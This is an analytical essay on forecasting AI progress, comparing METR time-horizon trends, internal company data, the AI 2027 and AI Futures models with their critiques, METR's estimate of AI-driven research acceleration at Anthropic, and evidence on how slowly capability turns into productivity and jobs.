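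The trial is good evidence that success on benchmarks doesn't automatically save experts time, and that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. It doesn't contradict the chart, because it tested people working with AI on familiar code, where their knowledge was most valuable. It also used models from early 2025, when the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that METR had trouble repeating the measurement because it is difficult to time a single task when developers run several agents at once. A developer who supervises three tasks for two hours has spent two hours on each by the clock, but an average of only 40 minutes of attention. METR was changing the study's design as a result, and was also trying other methods, such as automatically analysing records of what coding agents had done. The 19% figure is therefore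 a poor estimate of AI's effect on developers in late 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides more recent evidence from the company's own staff. OpenAI grouped the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long a person would need, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had completed them. Success generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably tilts the results towards work that is easy to check.

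In its November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). That 54-point difference is more than twice the improvement from March to October.

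With differences this large, the average success rate depends heavily on which tasks researchers delegate. If they moved 20% of their requests from inference code to training-run checks, the average would rise by about 11 points without any improvement in the models. The September post lists monitoring runs among the uses that had grown notably, but it also reports that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Nobody can tell from the averages alone which effect was larger.

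### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement, because AI research depends on choices that no program can grade, such as which direction to pursue. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

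Yet METR also rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These results are compatible if the bar is lower than the standard a design must meet for METR's staff to use it. A count of useful designs can stay at zero for years while the designs improve, then rise quickly once they are good enough to use. The zero shows that the ability is low now, but it isn't evidence that the ability has stopped growing.

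Researchers can't yet estimate a growth rate from these tests. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, but he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to directly challenge chart-based forecasts. Naam compares two estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, one from work inside either company and the other from converting a model's ECI score into a METR horizon. The converted figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

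A second comparison in the same essay gives much larger ratios. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate of the internal horizon for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. Those estimates must therefore be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. If the 33-fold ratio uses the same 12 minutes, the converted horizon for OpenAI's own model is 6.6 hours. Changing the model on the benchmark side therefore makes the gap four times as large, even though the evidence about real work is the same.

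The converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is too high judging by METR's later measurements. A model's 50% horizon is typically four to six times its 80% horizon, so the converted figure implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, far above the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues found in November. Much of the 133-fold gap therefore comes from an error in converting the index rather than a difference between tests and work. The conversion is least reliable for the newest models, which had nearly saturated METR's old tasks.

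The 33-fold claim holds up better under this check. Dividing METR's 27 hours by five gives an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. But Moss argues that METR overstates the 80% horizon tenfold, and if he is right, the gap shrinks to about threefold.

Naam's addendum addresses another objection, that some tasks people give to AI are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't provide, or describe the task too vaguely for anyone to complete. METR can screen out most such tasks because it usually has people try them first. Kwa raised the same problem for METR's own measurements, because if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

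To see how much this matters at 80%, take a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on tasks that can be done, and add some that can't:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | none |

With 15% of tasks impossible, the model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on very short tasks. The 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third, so impossible tasks affect a comparison at 50% much less. OpenAI's 46% success on two- to four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Impossible tasks might explain much of the 33-fold gap, but they would have to be very common to explain the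 twelvefold gap at 50%.

Differences between companies complicate the comparison further, because the best public model may not be the one OpenAI's researchers use. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025 and is now steeper. OpenAI's internal data might therefore understate what is happening at Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures. Google's estimate is close to OpenAI's, though, so the gap isn't limited to one company.

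### A lower level or slower growth

If AI time horizons on real work are a constant fraction of those on tests, they trail by a fixed time. Horizons a twelfth as long trail by 3.6 doublings, or 13 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. A 33-fold gap means a delay of 18 months. Slower growth on real work is a more serious problem, because the delay gets longer the further ahead the target is.

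An 80% horizon of one working month is 9.7 doublings from Naam's figure of 12 minutes in October 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon on real work reaches that length in September 2029, about a year and a half later than METR's chart suggests. If each doubling takes twice as long, the date is August 2032.

Naam's evidence for slower growth is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much less between June and October than the charts' trend implies. Four months is a short time to measure such a trend, because at the charts' pace the horizon would double only about once. That would raise success on tasks at the 80% horizon by about eight percentage points, and a modest change in the tasks researchers delegate could hide a rise of that size.

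OpenAI's figures for two- to four-hour tasks cover a longer period and suggest faster growth. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. On a curve as steep as METR's, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6, so the gain corresponds to 1.8 doublings, or one every four months. If success falls more gradually with length on real tasks than on METR's, the same gain implies even faster growth. The estimate is rough, and a shift towards easier kinds of work could have made growth look faster than it was, but four months is close to METR's 3.6.

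The evidence that AI performs worse on real work than on test tasks is much stronger than the evidence that it improves more slowly there. The evidence for worse performance comes from maintainers who reject fixes that passed the tests, from METR's messier tasks, and from two companies' internal records. The companies' data on growth conflict and cover less than a year, and their staff are unusually skilled at using AI. Epoch AI found most of the recent speed-up in programming and mathematics, so growth may also be slower in other fields. A forecaster can reasonably add one to two years to a date taken from a trend chart for checkable software work, but has no measured growth rate to use for work that depends mainly on judgement.

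## Forecasts that add a feedback loop

If AI does part of the work of AI research, better models speed up the research that produces the next models. A straight line through METR's chart includes this feedback loop only to the extent that it has already affected the data, and Whitfill and colleagues left it out of their main forecast. Other forecasters have built their models around it. They need to predict AI research acceleration, the factor by which AI tools speed up overall AI progress. At a factor of two, one year brings as much progress as two years would without AI's help.

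### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic simulated when the world would get its first "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people.

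The simpler of their two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the horizon for a superhuman coder at a month and a half, while Lifland set it at ten years to allow for the limits of METR's tasks. Both gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

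Each simulation adds the feedback loop to whichever curve it uses. As simulated progress approaches the threshold, algorithmic research speeds up. The forecasters averaged its speed with a constant speed of one for compute, so algorithmic research at three times the normal speed makes overall progress twice as fast. If 24 months of work remain at the old pace, and the overall speed rises exponentially from one to four as the work gets done, the work takes 13 months.

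Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", first estimates when models will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds time for further obstacles, such as working on larger and more complex software. The central estimates are about 18 months for the horizon step and about 24 months for the obstacles.

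### What one parameter does

Let d be the time each doubling takes as a fraction of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes four months, n doublings take

4 × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = 4 × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months.

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − d) months. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 and leaves out any further speed-up from AI research.

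| Target horizon | d = 1 | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 11 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| One working year | 25 months | 22 months | 19 months |
| Ten working years | 38 months | 31 months | 25 months |
| A thousand working years | 65 months | 45 months | 33 months |
| Infinite | never | 80 months | 40 months |

d hardly matters for a month-long horizon, so we can't learn much about its value from the data so far, but it matters more than almost anything else for distant targets.

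The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025 to replace the AI 2027 model, has a similar parameter d that describes how much effective compute each doubling needs. The forecast date therefore also depends on how fast compute grows and algorithms improve. With the default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters chosen by hand to give a 2027 date, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

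The main argument for a value below 1 is that an AI able to do every human task at least 80% of the time would have an infinite 80% horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. However, the horizon stays finite if every step carries a small risk of an error the AI can't undo. People also fail more often on METR's longer tasks. The AI 2027 forecasters acknowledged that horizons might never become infinite under METR's definition.

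They also guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each stretch is nearly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so d = 0.9 fits the guess. But this only converts one guess into another, and nobody has measured either.

### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long examination of the AI 2027 model and its code. Titotal first objected that many curves grow faster than an exponential, and the forecasters had given little reason for choosing one that becomes infinite on a fixed date. After that date the formula returns complex numbers. Titotal fitted a different accelerating curve to the same data almost as well, and that curve gave a 2030 horizon of a few months instead of infinity.

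One of the forecasters' arguments for acceleration was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. If the delay falls from seven months to one, two models finished 24 months apart are released only 18 months apart. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Another complaint was that AI's current ability hardly affects the result. On the accelerating curve, with no speed-up from AI research, going from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes about 29 months. A Reddit user tried starting the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter but adds only 15 months on the same curve. An exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time would add 13 years. A forecast that changes so little with an absurd starting point makes little use of evidence about AI's current ability.

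The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran the feedback formula backwards, it implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The forecasters had set the present speed-up to a reasonable value without checking what the formula implied for earlier years.

The simulations also left out some of the uncertainty. Every one started at exactly 15 minutes, and every accelerating one used exactly 10%, although the result depends heavily on that number. In the preferred method, the forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had entered themselves. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates. After comparing a widely shared graph of the forecast with real simulation runs, Lifland also agreed that the graph didn't represent the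 model.

### Replies and revisions

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and promised to fix most of them. They didn't accept that the mistakes overturned their main conclusion, that there was a serious possibility of superhuman coders by 2027. They also challenged critics to produce a better forecast, since people have to base their decisions on some view of the future.

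Lifland's revised 2025 model treated the 10% figure as uncertain and moved the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later, to 2030 in the preferred version. It also gave about a 90% chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, often after a delay, but titotal thought this was no better justified than the original curve.

The AI Futures Model that followed has three stages: automating coding, automating "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and an intelligence explosion. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder milestone, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their April update moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

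Part of that change came from data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to four after METR released new tasks and results. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This second revision removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace, but it is based on his impression of the model rather than a measurement of what automated coding requires.

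By August the group had largely conceded titotal's point about the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described two "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The group therefore added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

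The uplift method, their favourite, extrapolates the doubling time of uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means no help. An uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three. This measure is closer to what the forecast is about, but it creates a new problem, because companies mostly learn about uplift by asking their own staff.

### When a detailed model adds information

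Lifland defends the model's complexity by arguing that a forecast should include a best guess for every important factor. Leaving a factor out is also an assumption, since extrapolating a straight line amounts to assuming that d is 1 and that AI's help with research will never bend the trend. Titotal objects that with so many parameters and so few data points, modellers can easily build in the answer they expect.

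A detailed model adds information when its parts rest on separate evidence and their combined effect is hard to work out without calculating it. For example, if AI makes coding ten times faster but experiments take as long as before, the effect on the pace of research depends on how much coding and experiments each contribute. A model can calculate that effect and show which measurements would improve the estimate.

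A forecast with a feedback loop mostly restates an assumption when one unmeasured number determines its result. Forecasters can check for this by varying each input across the range that the evidence allows. METR's record is compatible with both d = 0.92 and d = 1, but superintelligence arrives more than a decade later in the model if d = 1. A date from the default settings therefore largely reflects the modeller's opinion of d. Running thousands of simulations doesn't help if they all draw d from a distribution based on that same opinion.

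Forecasters can still build trust in a model by giving probabilities for events only months away. The AI Futures Model included such probabilities for the size of the feedback, and they were soon tested against an outside measurement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't test unreleased models themselves. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

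METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

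That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fit the data about equally well. Any such comparison depends on the index having even steps. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

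When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement and give a reason to prefer the lower figure. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check the reasoning behind that share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that other developers couldn't benefit from confidential information. Brinsa reports that METR's team wasn't unanimous about the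 twofold figure and that Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The redactions make the estimate hard to verify, but it still has some value. METR controlled its own conclusions, had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and was willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

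### How much faster researchers must be working

A twofold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) If training compute and algorithms normally each contribute one unit of growth in effective compute, and AI speeds up only the algorithms, then algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

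Better algorithms in turn take both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute).

With no extra compute, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much effective labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour over time. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold today, with wide uncertainty.

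Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement adds little confidence. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, for reasons including its sample size, its framing and how poorly people answer such questions. Cotra's figure could also easily have been four or 20 under other reasonable assumptions.

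### The November revision

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They concluded that, with AI's help, progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's.

The 1.7 is roughly what we get by taking the excess over the old rate and multiplying it by METR's 80%:

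| Estimate of overall speed | Part caused by AI, at 80% |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52 |

The second row would hardly have been surprising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

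The revised forecasts are for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

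### Are the methods independent?

Lifland and colleagues reached these dates with several methods:

| Method | Main evidence or assumption | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending labour uplift | Staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending automation levels | Anthropic's data on its research tasks | Late 2027 |
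| Extending uplift per point of ECI | Capability scores and estimated uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI research can accelerate through software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | METR's estimate, read as a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall within a year of one another, but they rely on some of the same inputs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates should be later. Anthropic also supplied much of the underlying data, so an unusual year there would affect the estimates of its progress, its automation and its employees' productivity all at once.

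The usual formula for averaging shows how much this matters. If each of n estimates has the same uncertainty σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has an uncertainty of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Six independent estimates would reduce the uncertainty by 59%. Six estimates with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by only 9%, the same as about 1.2 independent estimates. Nobody knows the real correlation, but methods that use the same inputs shouldn't count as independent. This also applies to Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which Anthropic's research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Todd says this lines up with other methods, but it relies on the same kind of Anthropic data as the third row of the table.

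The filtered model needs particular caution. Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and its parameter distributions and selected the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which treats METR's uncertain estimate as if it were known. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and METR's evidence is ten times as likely with such a speed-up as without it. The chance then rises to about 29%, not 100%. Anyone who thinks the speed-up is more likely than 29% must also doubt the model that made it so unlikely, and so has less reason to trust the model's later dates.

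The results also depend on what the filter requires. Adding a requirement that the speed-up be 1.2 in May 2026 makes the dates later, because it rules out many of the simulations in which feedback grows fastest.

Public models are only a partial check, but they don't clearly show a doubled pace. METR had estimated that horizons doubled about every 131 days for models since 2023. If progress had doubled in speed everywhere, horizons would now double in roughly 66 days, but METR's November estimate is about 110 days. This doesn't refute the assessment, which is about one company and includes its unreleased models. A slope fitted to several years of data is also slow to reflect a recent change. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Epoch AI's evidence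 of acceleration doesn't bear on this question, because it concerns the earlier change that came with reasoning models.

### The case for and against the model

The November result supports the forecasters' decision to model feedback at all. A forecast that extended METR's line without feedback could not have predicted that AI would become a major cause of faster progress. *AI 2027* did predict this, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up puts reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found slower progress than the scenario on other quantities. Titotal's objections to the curve and the code still hold, because a poorly justified model can correctly predict the direction of change.

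A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 4% chance happen about 4% of the time. One surprise doesn't prove poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts at 4% has a 56% chance of seeing at least one come true. But this surprise concerned the model's central quantity and came less than three months after the forecast, and it was even less likely under the other forecasters' versions. If METR is right, the model's range was much too narrow.

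The group also moved its dates later in 2025, then earlier in 2026. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the original scenario will look more accurate than the more careful model that replaced it. That would be evidence that the forecasters' early intuition was good, but not that their later models improved on it.

The surprise and the new forecasts both depend on the estimate of AI's contribution. If it is nearer 1.3 than 1.7, the August model was less wrong, but much of the reason for moving the dates to 2027 disappears. Similar assessments at other companies and new measurements of public models during 2027 would help settle this. If research at the leading companies is running at twice its old pace and still speeding up, METR's doubling time should soon fall well below 3.6 months.

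## From capability to effects on society

Even if AI companies automate their own research in 2027, that date doesn't tell anyone when hospitals will need fewer doctors or when national output will grow faster. Loose forecasts of such effects tend to merge four things: what a model can do, what products make usable, what people and firms adopt, and what changes in output, jobs or safety as a result. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the slides of *AI as Normal Technology*, pairs each stage with its own kind of evidence:

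| Stage | Example from radiology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model finds tumours in test images | Benchmarks |
| Products | Software works with a hospital's scanners and records | Uplift studies, which measure how much a tool helps its users |
| Adoption | Hospitals buy the software and doctors use it | Surveys |
| Effects | Doctors miss fewer cancers, or hospitals hire fewer doctors | Economic indicators |

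METR's chart is evidence about the first row only.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known case for slow effects. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society as earlier technologies did, through slow and uncertain adoption. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

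Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for new methods that make models more capable, "innovation" for products that put those methods to use, and "adoption" for the decision to use a product. The last stage is diffusion. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, describes it as the changes in work processes, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption. Each stage has its own speed limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

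They also expect slow adoption to hold back the technology itself. According to Narayanan's slides, AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which is possible only where people use it. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, researchers create superintelligence in a laboratory, in relative isolation.

Their historical comparison is the electrification of factories. The first central power stations in the United States opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in the country's factories. They reached half about forty years after the first stations opened. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little.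 The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. That often required a new building, and owners had little reason to scrap a factory that still made money. The economic historian Paul David linked the spread of these smaller motors to the jump in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

Electrification is good evidence that a powerful technology can take decades to raise productivity, but we can't infer much from it about how long AI will take. Factory owners had to buy motors and put up buildings, while a firm can get a better AI model through software it already uses. Some recent technologies, such as smartphones and social media, also spread within years. The comparison is more useful for showing why firms need to reorganise. A firm that puts AI into its old routines may gain as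 little as a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that many steps separate the two. They say this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. The guide also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its predictions about the technology proved very accurate, but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This is only one forecaster, but it suggests that skill at forecasting capability doesn't carry over to forecasting its effects.

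In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) restates the framework more cautiously with regard to self-improvement, defending it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. Even then, Narayanan argues, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The exception has become more important since that talk in July. Three months later, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The feedback behind this speedup could produce a discontinuity, although a doubled pace isn't one itself. A forecaster who applies the framework to the 2030s therefore also needs to judge how strong that feedback will become.

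### Why a faster task isn't an equally faster job

Suppose AI makes half of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. A job of ten hours then takes five hours plus half an hour, so the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, then

speed of the whole job = 1/((1 − s) + s/k).

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI's part ten times faster | AI's part instant |
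|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If AI does half of a job ten times faster than before, making that half instant would increase the overall speed by only another 10%. Extending AI to the rest of the job matters much more, and most of the gain comes at the end. If AI's part is instant, going from 90% of the job to 99% raises the overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times. A steady spread of AI across tasks could therefore have modest effects for years and then very large ones.

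The formula assumes that people need every part of the job in the same proportions as before. If they can make do with less of the slow part, it limits the whole job less. Software is a good place to measure this because programmers write code, submit it for review and release it in a clear sequence.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

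| Measure | Multiple of the previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

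Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people to review and launch it. To see what this implies, take a single stage with equal weights on code (a) and human effort (h), both starting at 1:

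output = (½ × a⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3).

With human effort fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times the code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below one.

These results are limited because developers chose when to adopt the tools and because the study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use. A count of releases also misses any increase in how much each release contains, so the 30% is a better measure of how often developers ship software than of how much useful software they ship.

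One company's records show a similar pattern in more detail. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that the company came close to the target only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with experience. The gains were largest in newer projects and very small in old code.

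Much of the extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no sign yet that quality fell, but some kinds of damage, such as code that nobody understands, take longer to appear. He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry because the company was keen on AI and did not limit its use.

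The two studies disagree on whether AI's effects follow model launches. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects followed the timing of major launches. At the software company, AI users' gains were not clearly larger after any of three launches, though the records don't show which model each developer used. If output responds to launches, a forecaster can predict it from the capability trend, allowing for a short delay, but if it depends on each developer's accumulated practice, the forecaster also needs to know when people began using AI and how much they use it.

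### Adoption, output and jobs

Estimates of the share of firms using AI vary widely between surveys. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) uses Census Bureau data to show that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that the Census figure has reached a quarter, and more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. But the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, taken between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. The samples and questions differ, and a survey that gives a small firm the same weight as a large one will usually produce a lower figure.

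A firm also counts as an adopter whether its staff use AI all day or once a week. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, note that nearly 40% of US adults under 65 used AI by late 2024, and that it had spread faster than personal computers or the internet had at a similar stage. Narayanan's slides give a similar share of adults but put AI use at only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Each productivity figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the calculation assumes that AI saves about a quarter of the time people spend using it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, likewise found adoption among US firms "widespread but shallow", with measured gains smaller than executives perceived.

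National statistics show little effect from AI so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effects on employment and productivity have been small. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries account for most of the rise since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but this explained little of the overall change.

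Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think most of the change in the labour market is still ahead.

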